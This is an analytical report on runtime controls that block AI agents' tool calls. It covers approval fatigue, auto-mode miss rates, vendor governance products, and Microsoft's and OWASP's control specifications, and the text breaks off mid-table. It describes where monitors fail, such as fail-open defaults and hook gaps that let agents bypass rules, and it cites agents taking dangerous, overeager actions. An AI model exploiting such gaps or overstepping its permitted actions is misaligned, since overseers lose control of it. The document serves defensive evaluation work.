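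Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Heavy use of agents might explain both the knowledge and the approvals, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used them. The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that was not representative, and it does not show that knowing about incidents makes developers careless.

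Repeated approval is also a poor sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A product that stops asking about an action because the user has approved it twenty times could therefore be relying on careless approvals.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a model checks most actions in place of the user. In the same experiment, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic designed both the product and the test, and a harder test gave a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 maintenance scenarios of varying vagueness, such as clearing out old branches of code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly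 blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Another Claude model decided which actions were acceptable, with some human checking, so these labels may contain errors as well. A plainly dangerous command is probably much easier to catch than one that is dangerous only because the user meant something else.

### False alarms at 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's own figures for auto mode: it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in real use and misses 17% of the overeager actions that it should stop. If the same rates applied to this firm, then on an average day:

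- false alarms = 0.4% × 9,990 ≈ 40
- dangerous actions blocked = 83% × 10 ≈ 8
- dangerous actions missed = 17% × 10 ≈ 2

The firm would have about 48 blocked actions a day, about 40 of them harmless. One person could review them all in under an hour at a minute each. If only one action a day were dangerous, there would still be about 40 false alarms.

At the rates in the BestHub test, a control would raise about 1,980 false alarms a day and catch only two of the ten dangerous actions. Reviewing the false alarms at a minute each would take 33 hours. The test scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a real firm should do better, but its result could be far from either estimate.

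Like Anthropic's testers, the reviewer would also see a few dangerous requests among many harmless ones. If that person caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions that the control had blocked, the firm would stop about one a day and release the other seven. Sending a blocked action to a distracted reviewer can therefore be worse than refusing it. For a firm with a few clear prohibitions, refusal without appeal may be safer, and it can leave the reviewer more attention for cases where the rules are uncertain.

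### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these studies use simulated companies and customers, and the simulation can affect the result, as it did for JevAct. Evidence from live use is scarce. Anthropic's false-alarm rate comes from real traffic, but that traffic is from Anthropic's own product. None of these studies followed a firm for several months to count how many harmful actions its control prevented, how much work it interrupted, or how often staff got around it.

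The people who built a control usually tested it too. Palumbo, Sankar, Reddy and their respective colleagues all wrote the rules for their own tests. Reddy and colleagues point out that they wrote their checks for the same policy and tasks on which they measured success, and that a fairer test would apply unchanged rules to new tasks. The researchers also chose what to compare their controls with, and few tried the easiest alternative, which is to state the important rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions.

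Attackers in these benchmarks are mostly less resourceful than real ones. Palumbo and colleagues used a single style of planted instruction on AgentDojo, written without knowledge of FORGE's rules. That knowledge can matter a lot. The two versions of the payment rule had identical results on the ordinary recordings, and only the forged account record, an attack aimed at the rule itself, revealed that one of them was nearly worthless. The models tested are often old as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are years behind current models, which may break fewer rules by accident but may also be better at finding a route the control does not cover.

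Some useful rules cannot be tested on existing attack recordings. Kekatos and colleagues found almost no approvals and no real timestamps in three collections, so these cannot be used to test a rule such as "send the data only if the customer agreed within the past 24 hours". In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded conversations, but the benchmark contains no attacks. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building a benchmark with both approvals and attacks, which would show whether a control can stop a thief's payment and still allow one that the customer has approved.

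## Do governance tools already include enforcement, and will it become a standard feature?

Most of the controls in those tests are research prototypes. A firm that wants to buy a control will find dozens of products sold as "AI governance". Frontier's November survey, *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), lists 46 vendors and groups of vendors. The large agent platforms already block forbidden tool calls as a regular feature. Compliance products are further behind. Several block only text, work with only one maker's agent, or rely on another company's software to do the blocking.

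### Five levels of control

The retailer's rule against sending customer data outside the firm is useful for sorting these products. Suppose the retailer's agent tries to email a customer's address to the courier.

| Level | What the product does | Does the email go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Stores the written rule and the name of the manager responsible | Yes |
| Observe | Lists the agent and logs what it sends | Yes |
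| Alert | Warns the manager about the email | Yes, usually before anyone reads the warning |
| Block on the vendor's own platform | Holds the email and refuses it | Only if the agent works outside that platform |
| Block on other companies' platforms | Does the same for agents that run elsewhere | No, where the product has a connection |

The levels apply to tool calls. Many products can also block text, for instance by masking a card number in a chatbot's answer, which is useful but would not have saved PocketOS's database.

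One product can be at different levels for different agents. Frontier notes that a product may list every agent in a company but be able to stop only some of them. It also warns that a lack of public evidence for a feature does not prove it is missing.

### Compliance and risk products

Compliance teams use governance tools to inventory a firm's AI systems, assess their risks and collect evidence for auditors. OneTrust sells one of the best known, and its marketing page *Runtime Controls* advertises a "unified enforcement layer" that can block access when a model requests a sensitive dataset.

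The technical documentation describes a more limited tool. Developers can build OneTrust's AI Guard component into their own applications, where it searches prompts and responses for personal data and passwords and can mask or block the text. OneTrust's *AI Guard* documentation recommends the component for development and testing, and advises against using it for the large volumes that customer-facing agents usually produce. If the AI Guard service is down, the application gets an error and must handle it. OneTrust's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests either queuing the text for another try, or passing it through unchecked, which would make the control fail-open.

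OneTrust can also send settings to the platforms where agents run. In a June slide deck, OneTrust (2026) describes pushing guardrails "directly to connected AI platforms", and Help Net Security's *OneTrust expands AI governance with real-time monitoring and guardrail enforcement* lists Amazon Bedrock, Azure Foundry and Databricks among the connections. OneTrust supplies the rule, and the platform blocks actions that break it. If the platform has no setting that matches the retailer's rule, OneTrust can probably only report the breach.

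OneTrust's *Ship AI Faster With Risk Control Where AI Runs* defines an "enforcement action" as an automated response, such as notifying an owner or applying a guardrail, so a notification alone can count as enforcement. A buyer who asks only whether the product enforces rules could truthfully be told "yes" and receive only email alerts.

Credo AI advertised enforcement before it had a product that could do it. Its home page offered "runtime action enforcement" in February 2026, but in May the company announced runtime governance as the next item on its roadmap. By July it had a product that, according to Credo AI's *Agent Governor*, can block an action, allow it, send it to a person or give the agent advice. The product works through the hooks in Claude Code, so it can block actions in another company's software, but only for that one agent. Versions for Codex, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot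 are in development.

Customers cannot yet write or upload their own policies to Agent Governor, so the retailer could use it only if one of Credo AI's ready-made policies fits. Credo AI calls the product a research preview and promises no level of service for production use. It argues, fairly, that an agent cannot reason its way around a rule built into the surrounding software, but the agent may still avoid the rule through gaps in Claude Code's hooks, such as files that a user mentions with the @ sign.

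Holistic AI, which previously monitored what agents wrote, goes further. Its *Runtime Agentic Enforcement* announces a move "from observation to enforcement". A customer can list the tools an agent may use, and the product blocks all others. It can also block particular commands before they reach the operating system. It works with Claude Code, Google's and OpenAI's development kits and several other frameworks, which puts it at the highest of the five levels.

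But developers must first build Holistic AI's software kit into each agent. Holistic AI's marketing page *What is Runtime Enforcement?* promises control across all the major clouds with "No gaps, no silos", but the product can't control an agent that nobody has connected to it. Holistic AI also tells customers that its logs will prove to an auditor that an agent could not have reached certain data. The logs can show that the product blocked the attempts it checked, but not that the agent had no other route to the data.

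IBM's products mostly observe actions and block text. IBM's *Now GA* announces the general release of monitoring for agents built on watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's agent platform. IBM's *watsonx.governance technical touchpoints* (2026) describes a Guardrail Manager that can block or mask responses. Azraq and Joubert's *Implement agent guardrails with watsonx Orchestrate plug-ins* explains that developers can add their own checks to Orchestrate as plug-ins, but these run before the agent processes a message or after it has finished. Checks at those points are poorly placed to stop an email that the agent sends halfway through its work. In April 2026 an IBM employee told a customer that there were plug-ins for agents but not yet for tools (IBM Ideas, *Implementation of WxO Guardrails for workflow*, 2026).

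IBM may be able to block an agent's tool calls. Novastack's *watsonx*, the documentation for an outside software library, mentions an IBM policy for validating an agent's function calls, or tool calls, but the policy's name alone doesn't establish whether a failed validation stops the call. IBM nevertheless has the highest position on a May 2026 chart of AI governance platforms by Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, so a buyer cannot read the chart as a ranking of how well platforms block agents' actions. Airia is a smaller company on the same chart. Its *Prevent Unrestricted Tool Access with Smart Agent Governance* describes if-then rules that either log or block an agent's use of a tool.

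### Agent platforms

Companies that run agents for their customers, as Amazon does with AgentCore, can enforce rules more easily because the tool calls already pass through their systems. AWS released AgentCore's Cedar policies for general use in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026. Since June, customers have been able to combine these policies with Amazon's content filters, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). AgentCore's gateway, like any other, covers only the traffic that passes through it, as AWS documents.

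Google has built a similar product, Agent Gateway, which was generally available by the end of July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*. Customers can write allow and deny rules based on the tool's name, the web address or whether the tool only reads data, and can test them in a dry run before they block anything, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud made its content filter, Model Armor, available on the gateway in June.

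Google also offers "semantic governance policies", which can deny a tool call and, by default, show the user the policy engine's reason. In September, Google Cloud began letting customers replace that reason with a fixed message, partly because an explanation can expose information. But Zheng and colleagues found that agents retry less when a refusal names the failed condition.

Both companies mainly control agents that use the companies' own gateways. In November, Google began a limited preview of agent governance across different clouds for software that runs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing applications on many servers (Releasebot, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

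Gartner puts Salesforce in the same category as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The category covers platforms for building and overseeing agents, and its listed features include policy enforcement, according to AgilePoint, a vendor in the category. Gartner's classification does not establish which tool calls Salesforce can block, so a buyer should ask for the documentation or try a forbidden call.

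### The Microsoft case

Microsoft has put enforcement into its Defender security suite, a free toolkit and a paid management product. By November 2025, Defender offered real-time inspection of every tool call by a Copilot Studio agent, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). The free Agent Governance Toolkit followed in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has seven packages. The central one, Agent OS, is a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs. It accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or the simpler YAML format, and *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that it adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to 99% of actions. The other six packages give agents verifiable identities, limit their privileges and shut them down in an emergency, apply reliability practices, collect compliance evidence, check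 plug-ins, and enforce rules during model training.

The toolkit attaches to other companies' frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit, at the points where those frameworks already let developers add code. It can block the actions of agents built on them if the developers install it. In the same announcement, Microsoft observes that optional security tends to go unadopted, which is a fair worry about this toolkit because developers have to choose to install it.

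Microsoft also calls it the first toolkit to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents with "deterministic" enforcement. OWASP is a software security non-profit. The word "deterministic" fits the toolkit's handling of some risks better than others. The toolkit uses a classifier that estimates the agent's intent to counter goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent. It takes a majority vote among models to counter false entries in an agent's memory. Both methods can be wrong in ways that a rule on tool names cannot. The policy engine is also stateless, like Cedar, so it could not apply the retailer's rule by itself.

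Microsoft wrote that agent governance was too important for any one vendor to control, and that it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. In August the trade press still described the toolkit as Microsoft's.

That August report, InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement*, describes a wider plan with nine domains, such as data, identity, security and agents, and four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. For the retailer, these functions would form a loop in which the firm writes its rule about customer data and a control applies it to each email. Monitoring would record the result, tests would check whether the agent is behaving well, and auditors would receive the records as evidence.

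Two sets of components provide the controls. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, has an AI Gateway that checks identities, applies usage limits and enforces policies on requests to models and tools. Inside the agent's loop, the toolkit and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification provide checkpoints where a risky action can wait for a person's approval. According to InfoQ, the plan also draws on Microsoft's products for data protection, identity, security and managing programming interfaces. A customer who wants the whole loop has to connect all of these, and Enterprise AI Digest (2026) describes that integration work as the main burden to plan for.

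The paid product is Agent 365, which Microsoft released on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). It costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, and is also included in a larger package, Microsoft 365 E7. Bought separately, it would cost a firm with 1,000 such people $180,000 a year.

How much Agent 365 can control depends on where the agent runs. It can restrict Copilot Studio agents and agents on employees' computers to approved websites. At launch, it could only find and list agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that feature was in preview. Microsoft promised to later add the ability to start, stop or delete those agents, but stopping an agent is a much cruder control than blocking a single email.

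Defender can block individual actions. In Copilot Studio, it can refuse a tool call before it runs, though several administrators have to cooperate to set this up, according to Microsoft's *Real-time agent protection during runtime*. On Windows computers, it uses the hooks in Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent to inspect prompts, tool calls and results, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft plans to add OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. The Windows protection is one of the few cases of a large vendor blocking single actions by another company's agent. It was still in preview in September, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*.

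On those computers, however, Defender looks for signs of prompt injection and doesn't apply the customer's business rules. If the retailer's agent emailed the address to the courier by mistake, there would be no planted instruction to detect.

### Independent security products

Security companies that do not make agents sell gateways too. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (July 2026) describes a product that gives each agent a short-lived identity and lets only authenticated agents make approved calls. The product also replaces a model provider's master keys with narrower ones for each user and team. NeuralTrust's *Guardrails* describes a gateway that inspects requests and responses, and blocks or changes the ones it flags.

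These products work regardless of who made the agent, but only on traffic that reaches them. The table compares them with the others.

| Product | What it can do about a tool call | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | Sends settings to other platforms, which do the blocking; AI Guard blocks text only | AI Guard recommended for development and testing |
| Credo AI Agent Governor | Blocks it in Claude Code | Research preview |
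| Holistic AI | Blocks it where developers have installed the kit | Announced as released |
| IBM watsonx | Observes it; blocks text | Monitoring generally available |
| Amazon AgentCore Policy | Blocks it at Amazon's gateway | Generally available since March |
| Google Agent Gateway | Blocks it at Google's gateway | Generally available by July |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Restricts network connections; only lists agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds | Generally available since May; the lists in preview |
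| Microsoft Defender on Windows | Blocks it in two coding agents if it detects prompt injection | Preview |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Blocks it where developers have installed the toolkit | Open source since April |
| Prisma AIRS AI Gateway | Blocks unapproved calls at its gateway | Generally available since July |

Prices are hard to compare. The toolkit is free and Agent 365 has a public price, but Amazon's launch announcement did not include a price for its policies, and Holistic AI invites buyers to request a demonstration.

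### Gartner's guide and forecast

The most quoted forecasts for this market come from Gartner, which published a *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* in February 2026. "Guardian agents" is Gartner's name for technology that supervises AI agents and keeps their actions within set goals and boundaries. The guide sets out mandatory features in three areas: tracing what agents do, continually checking that they remain secure and compliant, and "runtime inspection and enforcement". The Hacker News carried a summary of the guide by Orchid Security, which sells identity products.

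A Gartner Market Guide defines a new market and names typical vendors without ranking them. The "mandatory" features therefore determine what Gartner counts as a guardian agent, but they place no duty on anyone. A vendor can appear in the guide with an immature product, and Gartner itself found that most deployments were prototypes or pilots.

In an older forecast, from June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. The press release gives no dollar value for that market and doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the percentage. Its only survey data come from a webinar poll, in which 28% of 147 technology managers had deployed any agents. Their answers don't show whether they planned to buy controls.

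The forecast also covers spending on all guardian agents, only some of which enforce anything. Gartner counts three kinds: reviewers that check output, monitors that watch and report, and protectors that adjust or block actions. Spending could reach 15% with very few protectors. It could also stay low while nearly every agent had a control, if platforms included it in their ordinary price. Gartner defines guardian agents as "AI-based", so it isn't clear whether Amazon's Cedar rules, which involve no AI when they run, would count.

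Gartner has a commercial interest in this market. It describes its clients as executives and technology providers, so it advises both buyers and sellers of these products. It also sells its full reports, including *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), which assesses 13 products against 13 criteria, including "Policy Management and Enforcement". Gartner states that its research is independent and that its opinions are not statements of fact.

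Vendors then circulate whatever suits them. AgilePoint gives the Market Guide away, Cato Networks highlights its advice to prefer products that are independent of the agent platforms, and Holistic AI advertises its place among the typical vendors. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but vendors who repeat its figure are not independent sources for it.

### Reasons to expect it as standard

The best reason to expect enforcement to become standard is that the platforms already control the point where it is applied. Amazon and Google already had gateways for tool calls, so adding a rule that refuses some of them was a fairly small step. Woolcock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026), argues that vendors who control identity, permissions and policy enforcement will shape how companies' work gets done, which gives every platform a motive to own that layer. Some of it is also easy to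 offer because it isn't new. Dickerson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that Google's related data and security platforms partly repackaged existing features.

Demand from buyers is harder to document. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) advises them to look for automated enforcement at runtime and forecasts that spending on governance platforms will grow from $492 million in 2026 to over $1 billion by 2030. Buyers often base their requirements on advice like this, so it may create some of the demand it predicts. The vendors' actions are better evidence. OneTrust, Credo AI and Holistic AI all sell to compliance teams, and all three have added or announced some form of blocking, presumably because they expect customers to want it.

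Larger companies are also buying the specialists. Litan, who co-wrote the Market Guide, said in IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were all acquiring AI security vendors that were moving into guardian agents. Frontier groups Lakera with Check Point and CalypsoAI with F5, which fits that account. Because these buyers are mostly security companies, their purchases make enforcement more likely to come with a firm's security software, but are little evidence of whether it will come with the firm's compliance software. Gartner expects more consolidation and warns that it may leave customers with products that no longer meet their particular needs.

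### Reasons to doubt it

A compliance product that only stores policies and reads logs can't block an agent's actions. To do that, it needs a software kit inside the agent, a hook from the agent's maker or a connection to another company's gateway, and each of these depends on another party's cooperation. Agents from outside suppliers may offer nothing to connect to. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* notes that such an agent may expose neither its plans nor its actions, so the customer has only the supplier's claims about how it behaves.

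Wrong blocks are a risk for the vendor as well as the customer. If a product stops a genuine payment, it is plainly at fault and the customer may want compensation, whereas people will mostly blame the agent for a leak that the product only records. The vendors' default settings suggest caution. Defender's default rule in Agent 365 only logs a suspicious action, and customers have to write their own rules to block it, according to Trent. On Windows computers, Microsoft recommends starting with a mode that only logs. Fear of liability would explain these choices, but so would a sensible wish to test rules first, and no public figures show how much each matters.

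Agents are also spread over many platforms. DataRobot (2026) complains that each cloud provider governs only its own cloud and each application vendor only its own application. DataRobot sells a product to solve this problem, but its complaint matches what Microsoft, Amazon and Google document. Gartner's Market Guide draws the same conclusion and recommends a neutral layer across all providers, so Gartner is predicting something quite different from a standard feature of each platform.

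### A forecast and how to test it

The ability to block a tool call is already close to standard on the large agent platforms. Most leading compliance products will probably advertise it by the end of 2027, because their competitors do and because sending a rule to Amazon's or Google's gateway is much easier than building a gateway. In many cases, the platform's software will still do the blocking. A single product that can stop individual actions by most of a large firm's agents, whoever made them, is much less likely by then. It would need hooks that many agent makers do not yet provide, and those makers gain little from supporting a rival's product.

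The 13 products in Gartner's June 2026 assessment would make a reasonable test group. At the end of 2027, a tester could connect each product to two agents on different outside platforms, give it a rule like the retailer's, and have the agents attempt a forbidden email. If at least seven of the 13 stopped the email on both platforms, using features in general release, cross-platform enforcement would have become a normal part of governance software. Products that only raised an alert, or stopped the email on only one platform, would not count towards the seven.

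A firm can own a product that includes enforcement and never turn enforcement on. Vendors could show how much customers use it by publishing the share of customers' rules that are set to block rather than to log.

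## What would let one policy work on agents from different makers?

It would be much easier to build a single product that can stop actions by agents from many makers if those agents paused at the same points and accepted the same verdicts. When Gen, the security company that owns Norton, built protection for several platforms, it found that an action it could block on one platform was never reported to it on another. Several groups published specifications in 2026 to remove such differences. Two of these, Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and OWASP's Agent Control Standard, have almost the same name.

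### What has to be agreed

For one version of the retailer's rule against sending customer data outside the firm to work on every agent, the makers of agents and controls must agree on where an agent pauses. If one platform calls the control before every tool call and another calls it only before the final reply, an agent on the second platform will already have sent the email by the time the control runs. The makers must also agree on what information the agent's software supplies, since a control that receives the recipient but not the message can't check the message for customer addresses. They also need a common language for the rules and a common format for the file that specifies which rule applies at which pause.

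Platforms also have to support the same verdicts. Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, has a verdict called "guide", which cancels an action and gives the model feedback so that it can try again. A platform that supports only "allow" and "deny" might cancel the action but lose the feedback, which helps stop agents from retrying the same action.

Finally, the agents would need to respond the same way when the control breaks. If the checking script crashes, GitHub Copilot blocks the tool call, while Claude Code and Cursor normally let it through, so the protection a firm gets from the same script depends on the agent.

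### What a shared interface would save

Suppose the retailer has 30 rules and runs agents on four platforms, each with its own rule format. Its staff must write and maintain four versions of each rule, or 120 in total. With a shared interface, they need only 30 rules and four adapters, each a piece of software that translates between one platform and the interface. Changing a rule then takes one edit instead of four, and adding a fifth platform takes one more adapter instead of 30 more versions.

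An adapter is more work than a rule, of course. If it takes as much work as *k* rules, the shared interface saves effort when

30 + 4*k* < 120,

which means when *k* is below 22.5. With only two rules, *k* would have to be below 1.5, so a firm with very few rules may do better to write them separately for each platform. The sums favour sharing much more strongly if somebody else supplies the adapters. There is also a gain in accuracy, since each of the 120 versions is another chance to mistranslate a rule.

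### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced its specification on 2 June 2026 as a new part of the Agent Governance Toolkit. The specification divides the work between a host, which is the software that runs the agent, and a runtime, which is Microsoft's program for evaluating the policy. The host pauses the agent and describes the situation to the runtime. The runtime returns a verdict, and the host carries it out. A file called a manifest lists the policies and specifies the pauses at which the runtime applies them.

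There are eight possible pauses:

- when the agent starts
- when a user's input arrives
- before a call to the model
- after the model responds
- before a tool runs
- after a tool returns its result
- before the final answer goes out
- when the agent shuts down

A policy can stop the retailer's email only in the pause before a tool runs. The pause after a tool returns is useful for marking a customer record as sensitive before the model reads it.

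At each pause, the host sends a snapshot of everything the policy may need, and the runtime arranges it into a standard input. For the retailer's email to the courier, a shortened version might look like this:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "to": "bookings@courier.example",
               "body": "Please collect from 14 Mill Lane." } },
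  "snapshot": { "ifc": { "source_labels": ["customer_data"] } },
  "annotations": { "address_detector": { "found": true } },
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The first field identifies the pause, and "policy_target" holds what is being checked, here the email's recipient and text. The snapshot contains the wider context, including a label the host attached when the agent read the customer's record. The last field comes from the manifest, where the retailer recorded that its email tool is cleared only for internal use.

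The annotations hold evidence that other programs, called annotators, collect before the policy runs. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the overview that accompanies the code, an annotator can be a classifier, a language model acting as judge, or an outside service. Its findings go into this one field, and the policy determines how they affect the verdict. The retailer could block every outside email in which the detector finds an address, or block it only if the agent has also read a customer record. Microsoft calls the runtime deterministic, which is true only for a given set of findings. If a language model judges the same email differently a second time, the verdict can change too.

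The engine evaluates the policy, usually written in Rego or Cedar, and returns one of the five verdicts listed in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*. Besides "allow" and "deny", these are "warn", which lets the action proceed but records or displays a warning; "escalate", which sends the action to somebody for approval; and "transform", which replaces the email or other target with a changed version, such as one without the address.

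If the policy, an annotator or the runtime fails, the result is "deny", and the runtime leaves the text unchanged. An escalated action is also blocked if the host has no approver to send it to. This is stricter than the defaults in Copilot Studio or Cursor, which let an action through when the customer's check does not respond. However, the rule covers only failures after the host has called the runtime. If a host does not pause before a tool call, the tool runs and no error is raised.

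### One manifest in Python and Node

In Microsoft's main example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the firm, which is close to the strictest version of the retailer's rule. The manifest connects one Rego policy to the pause before a tool call. It specifies where in the snapshot the runtime will find the tool's name and inputs, and it lists the email tool with an "internal" clearance.

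A program written in Python loads this manifest and submits a snapshot in which the agent is about to email an outside address. The runtime returns "deny". A second program, written in JavaScript for the Node platform, loads the same file unchanged, submits the same snapshot and gets the same answer. Microsoft also tests that its .NET and Rust versions return the same verdicts on the same snapshots.

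These programs all call the same core, which Microsoft wrote in Rust, so it is not very surprising that they agree. The example shows that a rule can move between programming languages. Moving it between makers depends on adapters, and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK* describes many, including ones for LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer kits.

The adapters cover only some of the ways to run an agent. OpenAI's Agents kit has three methods for starting one. Microsoft's adapter checks the ordinary method and blocks the other two, one of which streams the answer as the model writes it. The adapter for MCP checks tool calls but not the documents and prompts that an MCP server can also provide, and it refuses known methods it does not support. Blocking whatever the adapter cannot check is the safe choice, but a developer whose agent relies on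 a blocked method must rewrite part of the agent or do without the control.

A firm can fit these adapters to agents whose code it controls. For finished products, it needs hooks provided by the maker. Microsoft's *Releases*, the toolkit's release notes, lists separate packages for the command-line versions of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. If an agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers and has no hook, the firm cannot apply its policy to it, whatever format the rules are in.

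### The host has to supply the history

Microsoft's runtime is stateless, like Cedar, so the snapshot must contain all the session information the policy depends on, including earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.

The specification includes a way to track data sensitivity with labels. When the retailer's agent looks up a customer, the policy can allow the result and return the label "customer_data" with its verdict. The host must store the label alongside the record, because the runtime does not keep it. When the agent later tries to send an email, the host includes the label in the snapshot, and the runtime applies the policy to compare it with the email tool's clearance and the recipient.

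Suppose the retailer's Python service stores these labels and its Node service does not, though both load the same manifest. On each service, the agent reads the same customer record and tries to send the same email to the courier. The Python service blocks the email, but the Node service sends it because its snapshot has no label showing that the agent read a record. Microsoft's tests would miss this fault because they start from identical snapshots. The fail-closed rule would not help either, because a missing label is not an error unless the policy's writer makes it one, as Sankar and colleagues did in LeanGuard.

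Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, objects that stateless engines ignore history, and proposes a protocol that draws on a ledger of past behaviour and can impose a waiting period after repeated anomalies. Microsoft's runtime can take history into account if the host sends it, so the objection applies only when the host does not. Rubinlake's September 2026 review, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, notes that the toolkit's own list of limitations includes a database read followed by a Slack message, where each step is allowed but the two together leak data.

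Before relying on a shared manifest, a firm should therefore test whole sessions on every platform. In each session, the agent should read the customer record through that platform's own tools before it tries to send the forbidden email, because sending the email alone tests the rule but not the host's memory.

### The current version

Microsoft published the newest .NET package, 0.3.1-beta.1, on 27 July 2026. The package's page in the .NET package library, *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.1*, lists it as a prerelease with only 215 downloads, a count that excludes people who use the other languages or take the code from the repository. In its documentation, Microsoft calls the specification a public preview and warns that details of the manifest may change.

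They have changed already. In the June announcement, removing sensitive text was an "effect" that could accompany another verdict. The edition inside the toolkit has no effects and uses the "transform" verdict instead. It also adds a section for approvals and a way to attach evidence to a verdict. Yet the manifests for both editions have the version number 0.3.1-beta. A firm that used an effect to mask card numbers in the first edition would have to rewrite that rule for the second, and could not tell this from the version number.

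### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May 2026 under the MIT licence. Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, coordinated it and had donated it to OWASP by 2 September (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). OWASP also has an Agent Observability Standard with the same three parts and some of the same hooks, so the two probably share an origin.

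Microsoft supplies a policy file and a program to evaluate it. The OWASP standard instead defines the messages that pass between an agent and a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which returns the verdicts. The Guardian could be an ordinary policy engine rather than an AI agent. Fogel (2026) explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that each security vendor decides how its Guardian works, but all of them use the same interface. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard and sells controls of this kind.

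The Agent Control Standard has three layers, one of which, Instrument, contains the hooks. Version 0.1.0 defines 16 hooks, but a platform only has to provide six: the start of a session, the arrival of a message or other trigger, a tool request, the tool's result, the agent's response, and the end of the session. The optional hooks cover memory, searches of stored knowledge, the start and end of a turn, the condensing of a long conversation, and the creation of sub-agents. At each hook, the Guardian can allow the step, deny it, modify it, ask a person, or defer the decision.

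The memory hooks would help the retailer catch a leak that rules about a single conversation miss. Suppose the agent saves a customer's address to its long-term memory on Monday and emails it to the courier on Wednesday. A Guardian could block the agent from storing the address, or detect on Wednesday that the agent has retrieved it. A platform that provides only the six mandatory hooks would not report the address being saved or retrieved.

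Trace, the second layer, records each step and verdict in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, two formats that companies' monitoring tools already read. The standard requires that recording not delay enforcement.

Inspect, the third layer, is an inventory of the agent's parts, called an Agent Bill of Materials. It lists seven kinds of component: models, tools, MCP servers, other agents, knowledge sources, memory stores and declared capabilities. The agent's software sends the full list at the start of a session, and the Guardian can refuse the session if anything on it is forbidden. In the more demanding version of this layer, the software also reports every change. If somebody connects a second email tool to the retailer's agent halfway through the day, the software notifies the Guardian, which can refuse the addition. This addresses the weakness of checks inside an agent's code, where developers can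 add a tool and forget to connect it to the checks. It still depends on the software reporting the new tool.

The standard also requires a running record of each session. Every entry adds to a chain of hashes, which are short codes computed from the data, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. In the mandatory version, the chain covers only facts about each step, such as its type. An optional profile adds a hash of the request itself. Neither version can reveal a step that the platform failed to report.

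Nearly everything in the Agent Control Standard outside its mandatory core belongs to an optional profile, including Trace, Inspect, provenance and digital signatures. A coding tool can meet the standard with the core alone, so a buyer learns little from a seller's statement that a product "supports the Agent Control Standard" unless the seller names the profiles. When an agent connects, its software and the Guardian exchange lists of the profiles they support, and the Guardian can reject an agent that lacks a profile the Guardian requires.

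The Agent Control Standard project has published adapters for Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's agent toolkit. According to its code notes, users install them by editing configuration files, without changing the agent's code. The Claude Code adapter has two automated tests that start the real program and try an allowed and a forbidden action. The Cursor adapter has only tests of its separate parts, plus instructions for checking the rest by hand.

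These adapters rely on the hooks that Anthropic and Cursor provide, so they have the same gaps. For example, they don't cover files that a user mentions with the @ sign in Claude Code.

### The two documents compared

| | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | OWASP's Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
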